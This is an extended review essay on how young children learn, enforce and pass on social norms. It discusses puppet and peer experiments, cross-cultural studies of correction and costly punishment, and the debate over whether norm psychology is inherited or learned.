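Each new example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by four, even though no example contradicts the wide one. The wide rule becomes less likely because the absence of corrections in the other three areas gets harder to explain as a coincidence. A single correction in the classroom would rule out the narrow rule.

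The argument depends on how the girl gets her examples. If she spends the whole morning in the corridor, she will see corrections only there under either rule. The table then no longer applies, and her beliefs should stay at 80% to 20% however many corrections she sees. A child who does not allow for having watched only one place will believe in rules that are too narrow.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several colleagues have argued that people learn the content of rules in roughly this way. He wants to explain, among other things, why people think that many rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. A rule against leaving litter in the park, for instance, doesn't usually require visitors to pick up other people's litter. A child need not be born with this distinction. If adults scold only those who drop litter, and never those who walk past it, each scolding makes the narrower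 rule more plausible, as in the corridor example.

The model shows that children could learn the limits of a rule from a handful of examples, but not that they actually perform this calculation. It also starts with a short list of possible rules, which a child has to get from somewhere. A child can't conclude that the rule is about the corridor if it hasn't occurred to her that places matter.

### Whom the rule binds

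A child who knows what a rule forbids may still be unsure who has to obey it. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) created two groups for an experiment with 64 three-year-olds. The experimenter, the child and the puppet Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves "Daxos". Another puppet, Henri, wore a black bracelet, spoke with a French accent and introduced himself as a "Fendi" from far away.

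One of the puppets then either played a new game differently from the experimenter or destroyed something she had made, for example by bursting a balloon on which she had drawn a flower. Each child saw only one puppet and one type of violation, four times. These are the numbers who objected at least once:

| | Max, a member of the group | Henri, an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game differently | 13 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
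| Destroyed something | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The experimenter had introduced every action with "We do it like this!", so children might have thought that "we" did not include Henri, or that, as a foreigner, he had not understood her. Schmidt and colleagues therefore repeated the game condition with 32 new children. This time the experimenter used a neutral "Look what I have here!" and the outsider had a German accent. Twelve of 16 children objected to the group member and six of 16 to the outsider, almost the same result as before.

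When asked afterwards which puppet should play with a toy dolphin, most of the children still chose Max if he had only broken the rules of a game, so they did not simply dislike him for breaking them. When he had been destroying things, only seven of 16 chose him. Ignorance does not obviously excuse Henri either, since both puppets had been watching when the experimenter introduced the rules.

The results for destruction are harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because the victim was always the experimenter, a fellow Daxo. Children who objected to Henri may have been applying a rule that applies to everyone, or they may have been defending a member of their own group. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to have Max destroy something belonging to a member of Henri's group.

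Children may expect conventions to apply only within a group because they assume that everyone in the group shares them. Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson described such an assumption in 2011. It would let children learn a custom from one member and apply it to all the others. It would also explain why children would think a Daxo who plays wrongly deserves correction, while a Fendi may have a different game.

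Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) extend the Bayesian account to this question. If teachers tell off only the older children for running, although the younger ones run just as much, a learner has more and more reason to think the rule applies only to the older ones. She can learn a rule for one group from the evidence alone, without any inborn tendency to divide people into "us" and "them". But the three-year-olds who met Max and Henri had no such evidence, because nobody had corrected a Daxo or spared a Fendi before the test. If these children reasoned as the model describes, they must already have expected game rules to be local, just as the girl in the corridor initially expected indoor rules to be general.

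Children's expectations about whom to learn from also depend on whether a person follows local customs. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two young women. One ate with a fork and cut paper with scissors, while the other combed her hair with the fork and cut up a banana with the scissors. Both women were confident and got the result they wanted. Each then built a tower of blocks, one with a double block in the middle and the other with two single blocks there.

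Twelve children built the tower in their own way. Of the other 33, 26 copied the woman who used her tools in the ordinary way. It again made no difference whether the women greeted the viewer and looked into the camera. Oláh and Király think children use tool habits much as they use language, as a sign that someone knows the local way of doing things. A simpler explanation is that a person who combs her hair with a fork seems silly, and children would rather not copy silly people. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the unconventional woman did not come across as a competent member of another culture.

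### Who may change a rule

Young children accept that someone in charge may change a conventional rule, as they did in Turiel's interviews. But preschoolers in a 1999 study by Gavin Nobes thought only adults had the authority to do so.

Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules*, asked whether children think differently about rules they made themselves. They gave groups of three five-year-olds a box of ropes, wooden cubes and marbles. Half the groups had to invent a game. The other groups were told that the objects already belonged to a game, and an adult taught each one the rules that one of the inventing groups had made up. The two sets of children therefore played the same games and differed only in where they thought the rules came from.

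A puppet later broke a rule of the game in front of each child. Normative protest was about equally common whether the children had invented the rules (35%) or learned them from the adult (36%). But when the puppet asked whether it could change the rules, the inventors were much more willing, averaging 1.28 on a scale from −2 (no) to 2 (yes), compared with 0.29 for the others. Five-year-olds can evidently think that a rule binds someone who has never heard of it and that they are free to change it.

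Among seven-year-olds, the source of the rules no longer mattered. Of those who had invented their game, 83% readily accepted a harmless addition, such as tapping an object on the floor twice before playing with it, but only 38% accepted a new goal. Among five-year-old inventors, 72% accepted each kind of change. The older children seem to have distinguished adding to a game from changing its constitutive rules, which would make it a different game.

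It is less clear why the five-year-olds were so relaxed about their own rules. The reason could be that they had helped make them, that they knew where the rules came from, or that no adult had been involved. Nearly half of the children who learned the game from the adult could not say who had invented it, and it is hard to judge whether one may change a rule if one does not know whose it is.

### Rules that nobody made

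*Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes three-year-olds as finding norms even where adults see none. An adult who sees a man play with the contents of a rubbish bag does not conclude that there is a proper way to do it, so by adult standards, a child who corrects Max in this situation is mistaken.

Inferring a rule from one action may still be a good policy. Most of the apparent customs a small child meets are real, and adults do not explain all of them. A child who waited for explanations would miss many customs, whereas correcting someone needlessly does her little harm. The experiments may also make her mistakes look more common than they are. An adult who handles strange objects in front of a child in a quiet room is more likely to be showing her a custom than a passer-by in the street is. Children also seem to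 keep many of their conclusions to themselves. Only 23% of the four- and five-year-olds in Hardecker and colleagues' experiment with the coloured tubes ever protested.

A child who has only seen girls skip rope may tell a boy that he isn't allowed to, although he is harming no one. The tendency that Roberts, Ho and Gelman found with imaginary groups would produce this response. Children usually apply conventions only to their own group, but that doesn't protect the boy, because he is a member. As a result, they are more tolerant of foreigners than of classmates who are a little different.

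The evidence is mixed on whether children become less strict about a rule after seeing people do things in more than one way. In Butler and colleagues' puppet study, a single counterexample was enough to weaken children's commitment to a rule that an adult had not taught them. In the coloured-tube study, among the children who had seen both a majority and a dissenter, seven consistently treated the dissenter as right and the majority as wrong, four did the reverse, and only three taught the puppets that both tubes were fine. The experimenter had told them that there was a correct colour, which made tolerance less likely, but adults often talk that way outside the laboratory too.

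## How enforcement passes norms on

A child who tells another child "It doesn't go like that!" is enforcing a rule, but the other child may learn nothing from it. There is plenty of evidence that children enforce norms but much less that they learn norms from enforcement, partly because the offender in most enforcement experiments is a puppet, which can't learn. Better evidence comes from experiments in which children correct one another, or watch someone else approve, object or punish.

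### Correcting another child in eight societies

Most of the children who scolded Max and the other puppets came from middle-class families in Europe and North America. For *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022), Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight communities, with other children instead of puppets as the apparent rule-breakers.

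Half the children learned to sort 16 blocks by colour (red or blue), and half by shape (round or square). A man on video explained the rule in their own language, saying "This is how you play this game", and they practised with a partner. On another day, children who had learned the same rule took turns playing and watching, which showed how often they interfered when nothing was wrong. Each child then got a new partner who had learned the other rule, though neither child knew this. One played while the other watched what looked like repeated mistakes.

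Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the player used the other rule. The rate was higher in every community, although the margins of error overlapped in Leipzig.

| Community | Setting and livelihood | Interventions when the rules differed | What observers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiǁom, Namibia | Rural; gathering, some wage work | Most | More orders than rules |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | Rural; farming, wage work | In between | More orders than rules |
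| Samburu, Kenya | Rural; herding, wage work | In between | More orders than rules |
| Quechua, Bolivia | Rural; farming, wage work | In between | More orders than rules |
| Wichí, Argentina | Rural; crafts, some wage work | In between | More orders than rules |
| La Plata, Argentina | City; wage work | In between | Both about equally |
| Pune, India | City; wage work | In between | Both about equally |
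| Leipzig, Germany | City; wage work | Fewest | Both about equally |

Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected city children to intervene more, because adults in larger communities are more willing to punish unfairness between other people. They thought that the Haiǁom, who were hunter-gatherers until recently and tend to tolerate disobedience in children, might not intervene at all. But Haiǁom children reacted most strongly. The experiment did not test two possible explanations for these results. Haiǁom children play largely without adult supervision, so they may be used to dealing with rule-breaking themselves. The low rate of intervention in Leipzig fits a survey in which German adults considered open confrontation less appropriate than Indian and Argentinian adults did.

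Children also corrected each other without words. They moved blocks, pointed and shook their heads, but rarely held or pushed the other child. In the five rural communities, observers were more likely to say something like "No, don't do it" than to mention the rule. Researchers who counted only normative language, as some puppet studies do, would have missed much of this enforcement.

### Whether the other child gives way

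Only 20 of the 188 players (10.6%) switched to the observer's rule. In those pairs, the observer had intervened 22.3 times on average, compared with 8.8 times in the others. Kanngiesser and colleagues estimate that each additional intervention made a switch 15% more likely.

This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the interventions caused the switch. Children who intervene a great deal may also be more forceful in other ways, and a player who switches may be giving in without thinking she was wrong. But the game was also a hard test of whether children learn from correction, because the players had already learned their own rule from the same kind of video as the observers and had practised it. A child who knew no rule would probably have been easier to convince.

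When two children insist on different rules, they have to find a way to keep playing. *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers* (Köymen, Lieven and colleagues, 2014) reports on recorded arguments of this kind between German friends aged three, five and seven. In some pairs, one child had learned to sort by colour and the other by shape. In other pairs, both children knew both rules and had to choose one. Three-year-olds were more likely than five-year-olds to argue about which rule was correct even when either rule would have worked.

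Two three-year-old boys, called Pete and Andre in the transcript, disagreed about whether a hedgehog magnet belonged with the other hedgehogs or with the magnets of its colour. They kept repeating their rules and never agreed. Two five-year-olds, Roger and Rafael, had a similar argument, until Rafael told Roger "You're right" and suggested that they start with Roger's way. Rafael kept his own rule but accepted that the game could have more than one.

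The younger children also worded their rules differently. In 91% of their normative protests, three-year-olds made a thing or an action the subject of the sentence, as in "Green has to go with green." They hardly ever said things like "You have to put the green ones there." If a child thinks of a rule as a fact about green things, she has little reason to negotiate it. The three-year-olds may have been copying the adult, who had taught the game in similar words, but the five-year-olds heard the same instructions and varied their wording somewhat more.

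Brinck criticises theories in which children come to understand norms through one-way enforcement, and stresses that people shape norms together. Her description fits Roger and Rafael better than Pete and Andre. In both pairs, each child tried to enforce a rule on the other, but only Roger and Rafael, the five-year-olds, ended up with an arrangement that neither had learned from the adult.

### Rules that children make and hand on

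Children can also create rules themselves. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2014), six groups of three five-year-olds worked out how to operate a marble run about four metres long. One child had to release the marbles, another to bridge a hole with a hand, and the third to steer the marbles into a bucket with a finger. They won prizes if enough marbles reached the bucket. The experimenters pretended not to know how the run worked, avoided normative language and left the room.

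The groups played seven rounds on each of two days. On the third day, the researchers split them up and put each experienced child with two newcomers. Normative language was uncommon, making up 734 of the 9,614 remarks the researchers analysed. It was most frequent when a group first met the marble run and when the newcomers arrived. Almost all general statements about how one plays, as opposed to what somebody must do now, came from the experienced children on the third day. The children seem to have used these statements mainly for teaching.

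Most of what the children taught followed from how the marble run physically worked. One group of boys, however, invented a rule with no practical purpose. If a marble missed the bucket or bounced out, they had to send it through the run again, even though they had already found that it would still count towards their prizes, and they might lose it on the second run. One boy announced this rule in the fourth round and the others went along with it. Two days of play later, all three taught it to their new partners in normative language. A girl in another group proposed waiting until the bucket held four marbles before emptying it. Her teammates refused, and she did not teach the idea to her new partners.

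These are only two anecdotes, but they complement the experiments with adult teachers by suggesting that five-year-olds pass on a rule once their group has accepted it, even when it is new and makes winning harder. Göckeritz and colleagues could not rule out that the children thought they had discovered an adult's rule. The newcomers also took part only on the last day, so nobody knows whether they would have enforced the boys' rule on anyone else.

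In *Children use rules to coordinate in a social dilemma*, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2019) studied children whose interests conflicted, unlike the three children at the marble run, who all wanted the same thing. Two toy trains carrying marbles moved towards each other on one track, and each player could steer one of them onto a side track. If both trains went straight, they crashed and neither child won anything. If only one swerved, its player got one sticker and the other player got three. If both swerved, each player got one. Groups of four children took turns playing in pairs for 20 rounds. During breaks, an experimenter encouraged them to think of a rule.

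By the last break, 16 of the 18 groups of eight-year-olds had made a rule, but only three of the 18 groups of five-year-olds had. During that break, the experimenter had a child suggest that the blue train should always go straight. Eventually all the older groups and half of the younger ones had a rule. Only one group made one without any prompting. The five-year-olds' discussions often consisted of each child announcing that he or she would go straight.

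Most of the rules were impartial. One group decided that the player whose name came first in the alphabet should go straight, but they often broke this rule and soon dropped it. Once they had a rule, groups won more stickers and quarrelled and bargained less. They also used more normative language, apparently to remind each other of the agreement. The researchers did not randomly assign groups to have a rule, but they controlled for the number of rounds played, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. One group of eight-year-olds had so much trouble with rule-breaking that they introduced a fine, paid in stickers.

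### Tattling

Young children often take a complaint to an adult instead of confronting the offender. Ingram and Bering (2010), in *Children's tattling*, observed 40 children in two preschools, who were about four years old on average at the start. Most of what these children told others about their classmates' behaviour was tattling. It was usually true and adults rarely ignored it, so a small child can use it to bring in someone with more authority.

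However, children rarely told on someone for wronging another child, so most of these reports were not third-party enforcement. In Ingram (2009), *Children's Reporting of Peers' Behaviour*, a thesis on preschools in Belfast, children were more likely to report acts when they were the victims. Dominant children tattled more, and so did children whom their teachers rated higher in relational aggression (hurting others through their relationships, for example by excluding them). Ingram also tested whether children report bad behaviour because they remember it better, but two experiments with stories did not support this. He concluded that children had strategic reasons for reporting it, some selfish and some concerned with the group.

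Children sometimes tattle on behalf of others when an experimenter gives them the opportunity. *Tattling as Punishment* describes two experiments, each with 32 three-year-olds, in which one puppet destroyed an object while another puppet was away. Children were more likely to tell the returning puppet if the object had been that puppet's than if it had belonged to nobody. They might have been afraid of being blamed, so in the second experiment the object was in a locked box, and everyone knew the children had no key. They still tattled, and none of them said anything like "It wasn't me" merely to clear themselves.

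The classroom observations and the experiments are compatible. Preschoolers may be willing to report a wrong against someone else but not do so often in a busy classroom, where they may not notice it or the victim may speak up first. In the experiments, the child was the only witness and spoke to the victim rather than to a teacher. Neither the observations nor the experiments show what children learn from tattling. The tattler and the offender could both learn from a teacher's response which rules adults will enforce, but the observers did not test whether either child behaved differently afterwards.

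### Learning from other people's sanctions

Even in infancy, children can learn from disapproval directed at someone else. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult do something with an object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. A second adult reacted either angrily or neutrally. Infants copied the action less after seeing anger, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. They may have learned only that this person gets angry, since they seemed willing to copy the action when she wasn't watching.

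Turner and colleagues tested what children do when a group's actions and reactions conflict. On video, 44 three-year-olds saw four adults take a toy out of a box by a slow method with useless steps. A fifth adult then used a quicker method. For some children, the group frowned and one member said, "No, that's not how you do it!" For others, the group smiled and the same member called it "a great way to do it". A third set of children saw no reaction. To check whether children simply copy what they have seen most often, the researchers instead showed a fourth set three adults using the slow method and one adult using the quick method three times.

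Each child tried three boxes. On average, children began with the majority's slower method on 2.91 boxes when the group had praised the quick method, 2.81 when it had disapproved of it, 2.45 when it had not reacted and 2.18 in the check on repetition. The group's reaction made no significant difference.

The experiment shows that a group's example can outweigh its approval of an exception, but not that three-year-olds ignore disapproval. When the group disapproved of the fifth adult, its actions and its reaction both favoured the slow method, and children who saw no reaction already copied the majority on most of their boxes, which left little room for disapproval to increase the number. The praise did favour the other method, but praising one way of opening a box doesn't mean disapproving of another. Each condition also had only 11 children. To find out how much children learn from disapproval,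 researchers would need to show equal numbers of people using each method and vary only the reactions.

Watching punishment has a clearer effect, at least on children's own willingness to punish. Salali, Juda and Henrich (2015), in *Transmission and development of costly punishment in children*, tested 245 children aged about three to eight at a science museum in Vancouver. Each watched a video of an older child who had six stickers and saw photographs of two other children. One of the two had either split four stickers equally with the other or kept all four. The older child could give up one sticker to make the child who had divided the stickers lose two. Some participants saw the older child do this, and some saw the older child decline. For the rest, the video stopped before the decision, supposedly because of a technical fault. Participants then faced the same choice about a different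 pair of children.

The most surprising results concern equal splits, which the older child had just called fair. Participants who then saw the older child punish an equal split had about six times the odds of punishing one themselves, compared with those who had not seen the decision. Seeing the older child decline to punish cut the odds to less than a fifth. With unfair splits, the effect depended more on age. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to follow the older child's example when that child chose not to punish. Seeing the older child punish made the clearest difference to the youngest participants, because many of the older ones punished unfair splits anyway.

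So children learn to punish partly by watching others do it, and they can learn to punish behaviour that they would normally consider fair. It is less clear whether the children in this study learned a norm against equal sharing. They may have thought that giving up a sticker to punish was how the game was played, much as children who copy a useless tap think it is part of the activity. To find out, Salali and colleagues would have needed to see how the children shared their own stickers afterwards, or whether they objected to an equal split outside the game.

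*Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments by House and colleagues in several countries. Children heard either that selfishness was bad and punishing it good, that equal sharing was bad and punishing it good, or that everything was fine. What they heard influenced whom they punished, but they followed the message against selfishness more readily than the one against equality. Children evidently don't accept every norm equally easily, at least once they have ideas of their own about sharing.

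### Paying to punish

Researchers regard giving something up to punish an offender as stronger evidence of commitment to a norm than protest. A child who tells Max that he is daxing wrongly loses nothing by it, and she may only be trying to help him. A child who gives up a sweet to punish someone must want the punishment more than the sweet. In the usual experiment, she also doesn't know the offender or the victim, and neither child is present, so she is not taking revenge and has little hope of better treatment in future.

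Giving something up to punish is not conclusive evidence either, because some children in Salali and colleagues' study did so to punish equal sharing after watching someone else do it. Researchers therefore compare how often children punish unfair and fair behaviour, just as they compare protests when Max makes a mistake and when he doesn't. They also vary how much children must give up to punish. In *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015), six-year-olds punished unfair splits more than fair ones, but five-year-olds did not. Children punished less when they had to give something up, so they cared about the loss, but some punished anyway.

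McAuliffe and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. An absent child had supposedly divided six sweets, either keeping all of them or giving half to another child. The participant could let the division stand or cancel it, in which case neither child got anything. Only some participants had to give up one of their own sweets to cancel.

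Across the six countries, children were more likely to cancel selfish divisions than equal ones. Older children cancelled selfish divisions more often than younger ones did in Canada, India, Peru and the United States. In Canada and the United States, children cancelled more when they didn't have to give anything up to do it. In Uganda, they cancelled selfish divisions more often when they did have to give something up, which is hard to explain if the sacrifice only discourages punishment. The capacity behind these similar results in very different places may be inherited, but other evidence is needed to establish that.

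The comparison between selfish and equal divisions has a weakness, because cancelling an equal division takes three sweets from an innocent child, while cancelling a selfish one takes nothing from the recipient, who had none. Some children may have spared equal divisions for that reason. Others may have cancelled selfish ones because they wanted the two children to end up equal, even with nothing. McAuliffe and colleagues note that children in the United States match the amount of punishment more closely to the inequality as they get older, which fits a wish for equality. That wish would still be a concern for fairness, but not necessarily a wish to punish.

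Children's loyalties influence whom they punish. In a 2014 experiment by Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken, described in Yale Daily News' *In-group punishment emerges early* (2014), children could give up sweets to punish unfair sharing. Six-year-olds punished more when the offender came from another group and when the victim came from their own. Eight-year-olds still punished outsiders more, but the victim's group no longer affected how much they punished.

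The three-year-olds who met Max and Henri did the opposite in games, objecting more to a member of their own group. The kind of rule may explain the difference. An outsider who plays differently may be playing another game, but an outsider who keeps all the sweets has no such excuse, and children feel less loyalty to outsiders that would stop them from punishing. Neuroscience News' *Young children willing to punish misbehavior, even at personal cost* reports on "Young children police group members at personal cost" (Yudkin, Van Bavel and Rhodes, 2020). As that title suggests, children will make sacrifices to keep their own group in order as well as to punish outsiders, so this explanation cannot be complete.

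Children who punish may be trying to pass on a norm by changing the offender's behaviour, or they may want the offender to suffer or the victim to recover what was lost. Three-year-olds seem to care a good deal about the victim. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2015) found that children this age intervened as often for somebody else as for themselves and preferred to return objects to their original owner. Older children are more interested in the offender. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, children in the United States tend to choose punishing the offender over compensating the victim.

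Some of this interest looks like a wish for retribution. Quartz's *Six-year-olds and chimpanzees will pay to watch punishment* describes a puppet show in which one puppet took children's toys and refused to return them. Six-year-olds spent a coin they could have used for stickers so that they could watch another character punish this puppet, but they generally did not want to watch a well-behaved puppet being punished. Four- and five-year-olds showed no such interest. The six-year-olds were only watching, so they were not teaching the puppet a lesson themselves, though they may have hoped to see it learn one.

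Punishment can change behaviour whatever the punisher's motive. McAuliffe and colleagues cite research in which children in the United States became more likely to share equally after a third party had punished them for an unequal division. This is direct evidence that enforcement affects the offender, but a child may share equally only to avoid another penalty. Researchers could test this by letting her divide sweets when nobody can punish her and watching whether she objects when another child keeps them all.

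## Whether the capacity to learn norms is inherited or learned

Researchers agree that children learn their community's norms from other people, but they disagree about whether the capacities that let children do so, which they call norm psychology, are inherited or learned. Some think that humans evolved capacities specialised for norms. Others think that children start with the general abilities they also use to learn about toys and food, and that they learn to think in rules from the people around them, much as they learn to read.

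### The case for an evolved capacity

In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich sketched a psychological system specialised for norms. One part detects signs that a norm exists and works out what it requires. Another stores the norm and produces an urge to follow it and to punish people who don't. In their account, both parts are innate, but the norms come from a person's surroundings.

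Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), explain how natural selection could have produced a capacity to learn norms. They argue that once people together knew more about tools, fire and food than anyone could have discovered alone, those who learned well from others had an advantage. Copying the majority, or people with prestige, is often a good way to learn, and it makes neighbours more alike. Being different then becomes a greater disadvantage, for example when someone uses the wrong gesture to warn of a viper. Selection therefore favoured people who recognised common practices and readily adopted them.

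In mathematical models, punishment and loss of reputation can sustain almost any costly behaviour once it is common, whether or not it helps anyone. A food taboo can be as stable as a rule that everyone must help dig the well. People who lived among such rules did better if they learned them quickly, followed them and noticed when others broke them. Groups with more cooperative norms then tended to displace other groups, so those norms spread.

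If this is right, children should be ready to learn rules that have no obvious purpose, as three-year-olds do in the daxing game. But the models show only that a specialised capacity could have evolved.

Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, compares humans with other apes and reaches the related conclusion that humans evolved a motive to conform. He suggests that human groups grew and split until people shared a group with strangers, whom they could recognise as members only by their behaviour, so it became important to act like one's group and to make sure that others did too. As evidence for this motive, he cites an experiment he ran with Daniel Haun. Two-year-olds and apes each found their own way to get a reward out of a device, then watched three others of their own species use a different method that worked equally well. Most of the children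 switched, but the apes kept to their own method.

In Tomasello's theory, norms grow out of shared intentionality, the ability to pursue goals and hold attitudes together with others as a "we". Humans inherit this ability but use it for many things besides norms, so the theory does not need a mental device that handles only norms. *Don't Neglect the Middle Ground, Inspector Gadget!* (Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy, 2023) describes such theories as a third position.

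### The case for general learning

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers the most detailed alternative in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), where she argues that small children follow and enforce norms without thinking about rules. A toddler learns that giving away a toy brings a hug in the same way she learns that reaching for a toy brings the toy. Even following a rule for its own sake can start with rewards. Heyes imagines a Victorian child who gets smiles for standing up whenever an adult enters. After enough repetitions, standing up becomes pleasant in itself, and the child does it without expecting a smile.

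Heyes explains the protests in puppet games similarly. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. A child who has just seen an adult use the bat is uncomfortable when Max lifts the board, and she has learned from experience that "No!" makes people stop. Her protest enforces a norm, although she is only trying to end an unpleasant surprise.

Explicit thinking about what is allowed or required comes later, mostly in middle childhood. Heyes calls it a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that children build from more general abilities through conversation and other social contact. Humans may inherit a greater interest in faces and voices and a stronger response to social rewards, but these help with all learning from other people, not just learning norms.

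Some of her evidence is about conversation. In Western families, parents who use more modal verbs, such as "must" and "may", have children who use more of them too. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story but can find it when they explain the story to an adult. The second finding is stronger evidence, because shared genes could explain why parents and children talk alike.

One objection to this account is that such a useful mental skill would eventually have become innate, since selection would favour children who needed less help to acquire it. Heyes replies with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn to fear both by the same process, and they lose both fears at the same rate. Selection has apparently changed what people notice without giving them a special way of learning about it, so selection does not always produce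 specialised learning. It may still have done so for norms.

Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, agrees that culture shapes explicit reasoning about norms, but doubts that the rest of norm psychology is just learning from rewards and disliking surprises.

### Overimitation in different societies

People who think the capacity is inherited often point out that normative behaviour appears early and in every society. Neither fact shows that it is inherited, because children may learn a great deal before they are three, and societies with similar problems may arrive at similar solutions. But if the behaviour appeared late or rarely in some societies, that would count against a capacity that develops on a fixed schedule.

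Researchers have compared overimitation across several societies. Overimitation is only indirect evidence about norms, since a child may copy a useless step for reasons unrelated to norms. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported in 2010 that children in Bushman communities of the Kalahari overimitated much as children in a large Australian city did, and suggested that the behaviour might be universal.

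In 2015, however, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found that children of the Aka, who are foragers in the Central African Republic, copied very few useless actions. Aka adults copied more, and children of the Ngandu, the Aka's farming neighbours, fell in between. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, summarise the result as showing that children without formal schooling overimitated only from the age of seven.

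The Aka adults' behaviour makes it unlikely that their children lack some necessary ability. More likely, the children took the box to be a practical problem, or people copy more closely as they gain experience of being shown things. School provides a lot of that experience, but Aka and Ngandu children differ in other ways too. Roman Stengelin, Robert Hepach and Daniel Haun stated the result of a later comparison in the title of their 2020 paper, "Cross-cultural variation in how much, but not whether, children overimitate". That result fits either an inherited tendency that experience strengthens or weakens, or a learned habit that most childhoods encourage to some degree.

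Frick and colleagues compared city children in France with children from a small town and a village in Serbia. They gave 208 children aged five to 12 a tall jar with a prize in a small bucket at the bottom, a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string. Only 67 thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook to lift out the bucket. Of those who failed, 80 then watched an adult wrap the string around the jar, which did nothing, and bend the pipe cleaner. When they tried again, 22 of the 80 wrapped the string around the jar first.

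The two countries did not differ significantly, but boys and girls did. The useless step was copied by 17 of 38 boys and only five of 42 girls:

| | Boys who copied | Girls who copied |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 of 18 | 4 of 25 |
| Serbia | 9 of 20 | 1 of 17 |

Frick and colleagues had not predicted this. About 40% of the earlier studies they reviewed had considered sex, and none had found a clear difference of this kind. The adult's sex is an unlikely explanation, because a man tested the French children and women tested the Serbian ones. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys explore more of the objects around them when they solve problems with tools, which would make them more likely to pick up the string. If so, the result has more to do with how children use tools than with how they learn norms. It also comes only from children who had failed to solve the problem themselves, so other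 researchers need to repeat it with different tasks.

Kanngiesser and colleagues' study of enforcement in eight societies is more relevant, but even its youngest participants were five and had already had years to learn from other people's corrections.

### What children could have learned by the age of three

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from the speech they hear, so some of that knowledge must be innate. A similar "poverty of the stimulus" argument about norms would have to show that three-year-olds enforce rules before they have had enough opportunity to learn to do so. Heyes points out that supporters of an innate norm psychology have rarely tried to show this. They note that nobody has to teach children to punish violations, but children can also learn things without being taught.

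Observations at home suggest that small children have plenty to learn from. Audun Dahl and colleagues recorded mothers with children in their second year and found that the mothers sounded angrier when the child hurt someone and more fearful when the child was in danger. A toddler who understands few of the words can therefore still learn from the tone that adults treat some kinds of misbehaviour differently from others.

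Adults also encourage children to follow norms. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from several societies. Kalahari San parents encourage eight-month-olds who hand things to other people. Nayaka parents in India send small children to other households with plates of food. Aka caregivers may insult, hit or withhold food from a child who refuses to share.

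Lew-Levy and colleagues also asked 66 adults in two villages in the Republic of the Congo how they had learned to share. The villages are home to BaYaka foragers and to the Bandongo, who fish and farm. When asked about sharing within their own group, 22 of the 35 Bandongo said somebody had told them how. Only four of the 31 BaYaka said this, while 24 said they had watched or imitated others. BaYaka adults seldom single out an offender. They may instead blame a failed hunt on bad sharing, condemn selfishness in a public speech or act it out as satire.

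The interviews rely on adults' memories of childhood, and people forget some kinds of teaching. No BaYaka adult mentioned having to carry plates to other households as a child, although the researchers saw children doing this every evening in the camps. Still, the interviews suggest that adults can pass on a strong norm with little explicit instruction, through what children see and do.

None of this directly explains how a child knows what to do when Max plays an unfamiliar game, since nobody has ever corrected her for daxing wrongly. She would need to have learned something more general, such as that adults usually have a proper way of doing things and that people get told off for departing from it. A few corrections can be enough to teach one rule, as in the example of running in the corridor, and a child who has learned dozens of rules this way has good reason to expect another. The poverty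 argument is therefore weak for three-year-olds. It would be stronger if infants enforced rules before they had been corrected much, but the earliest reports of enforcement concern children of about 18 months, who have already heard "no" many times.

### When societies begin to differ

If children learn norms from their community, they should come to behave more like the adults around them and less like children elsewhere. Lew-Levy and colleagues report that differences between societies in how generously children share begin to grow at about seven to ten years of age.

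Bailey House and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in eight societies, adults' sharing matched what other members of their society judged to be right. Children's responses to new information about what one should do developed similarly in all eight. In middle childhood, as children became more responsive to such information, their sharing also began to differ between societies.

House and colleagues interpret this as a universal norm psychology producing diverse behaviour, as one would expect from Chudek and Henrich's theory. But Heyes also expects a change in middle childhood, when explicit thinking about norms becomes more influential. If adults in all eight societies talk to children about rules and expect more of them at about that age, children could develop similarly without a specialised capacity. The timing would favour a specialised capacity only if it stayed the same among children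 with very different experiences.

Heyes cites research in which three-year-olds in China favoured people they had seen helping others, while children in Germany did so only at five. This suggests that experience affects when the behaviour appears, though an inherited capacity could also depend on experience.

In the two Congolese villages, researchers could compare norms that children encounter at different ages. BaYaka and Bandongo children see sharing within their own group from infancy, but exchanges between the groups become common only in adolescence, when, for example, Bandongo teenagers hire BaYaka friends to hunt. Before collecting data, Pope-Caldwell, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, published their prediction that children would start making the same choices as adults at a younger age when sharing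 within their own group than when sharing with the other group.

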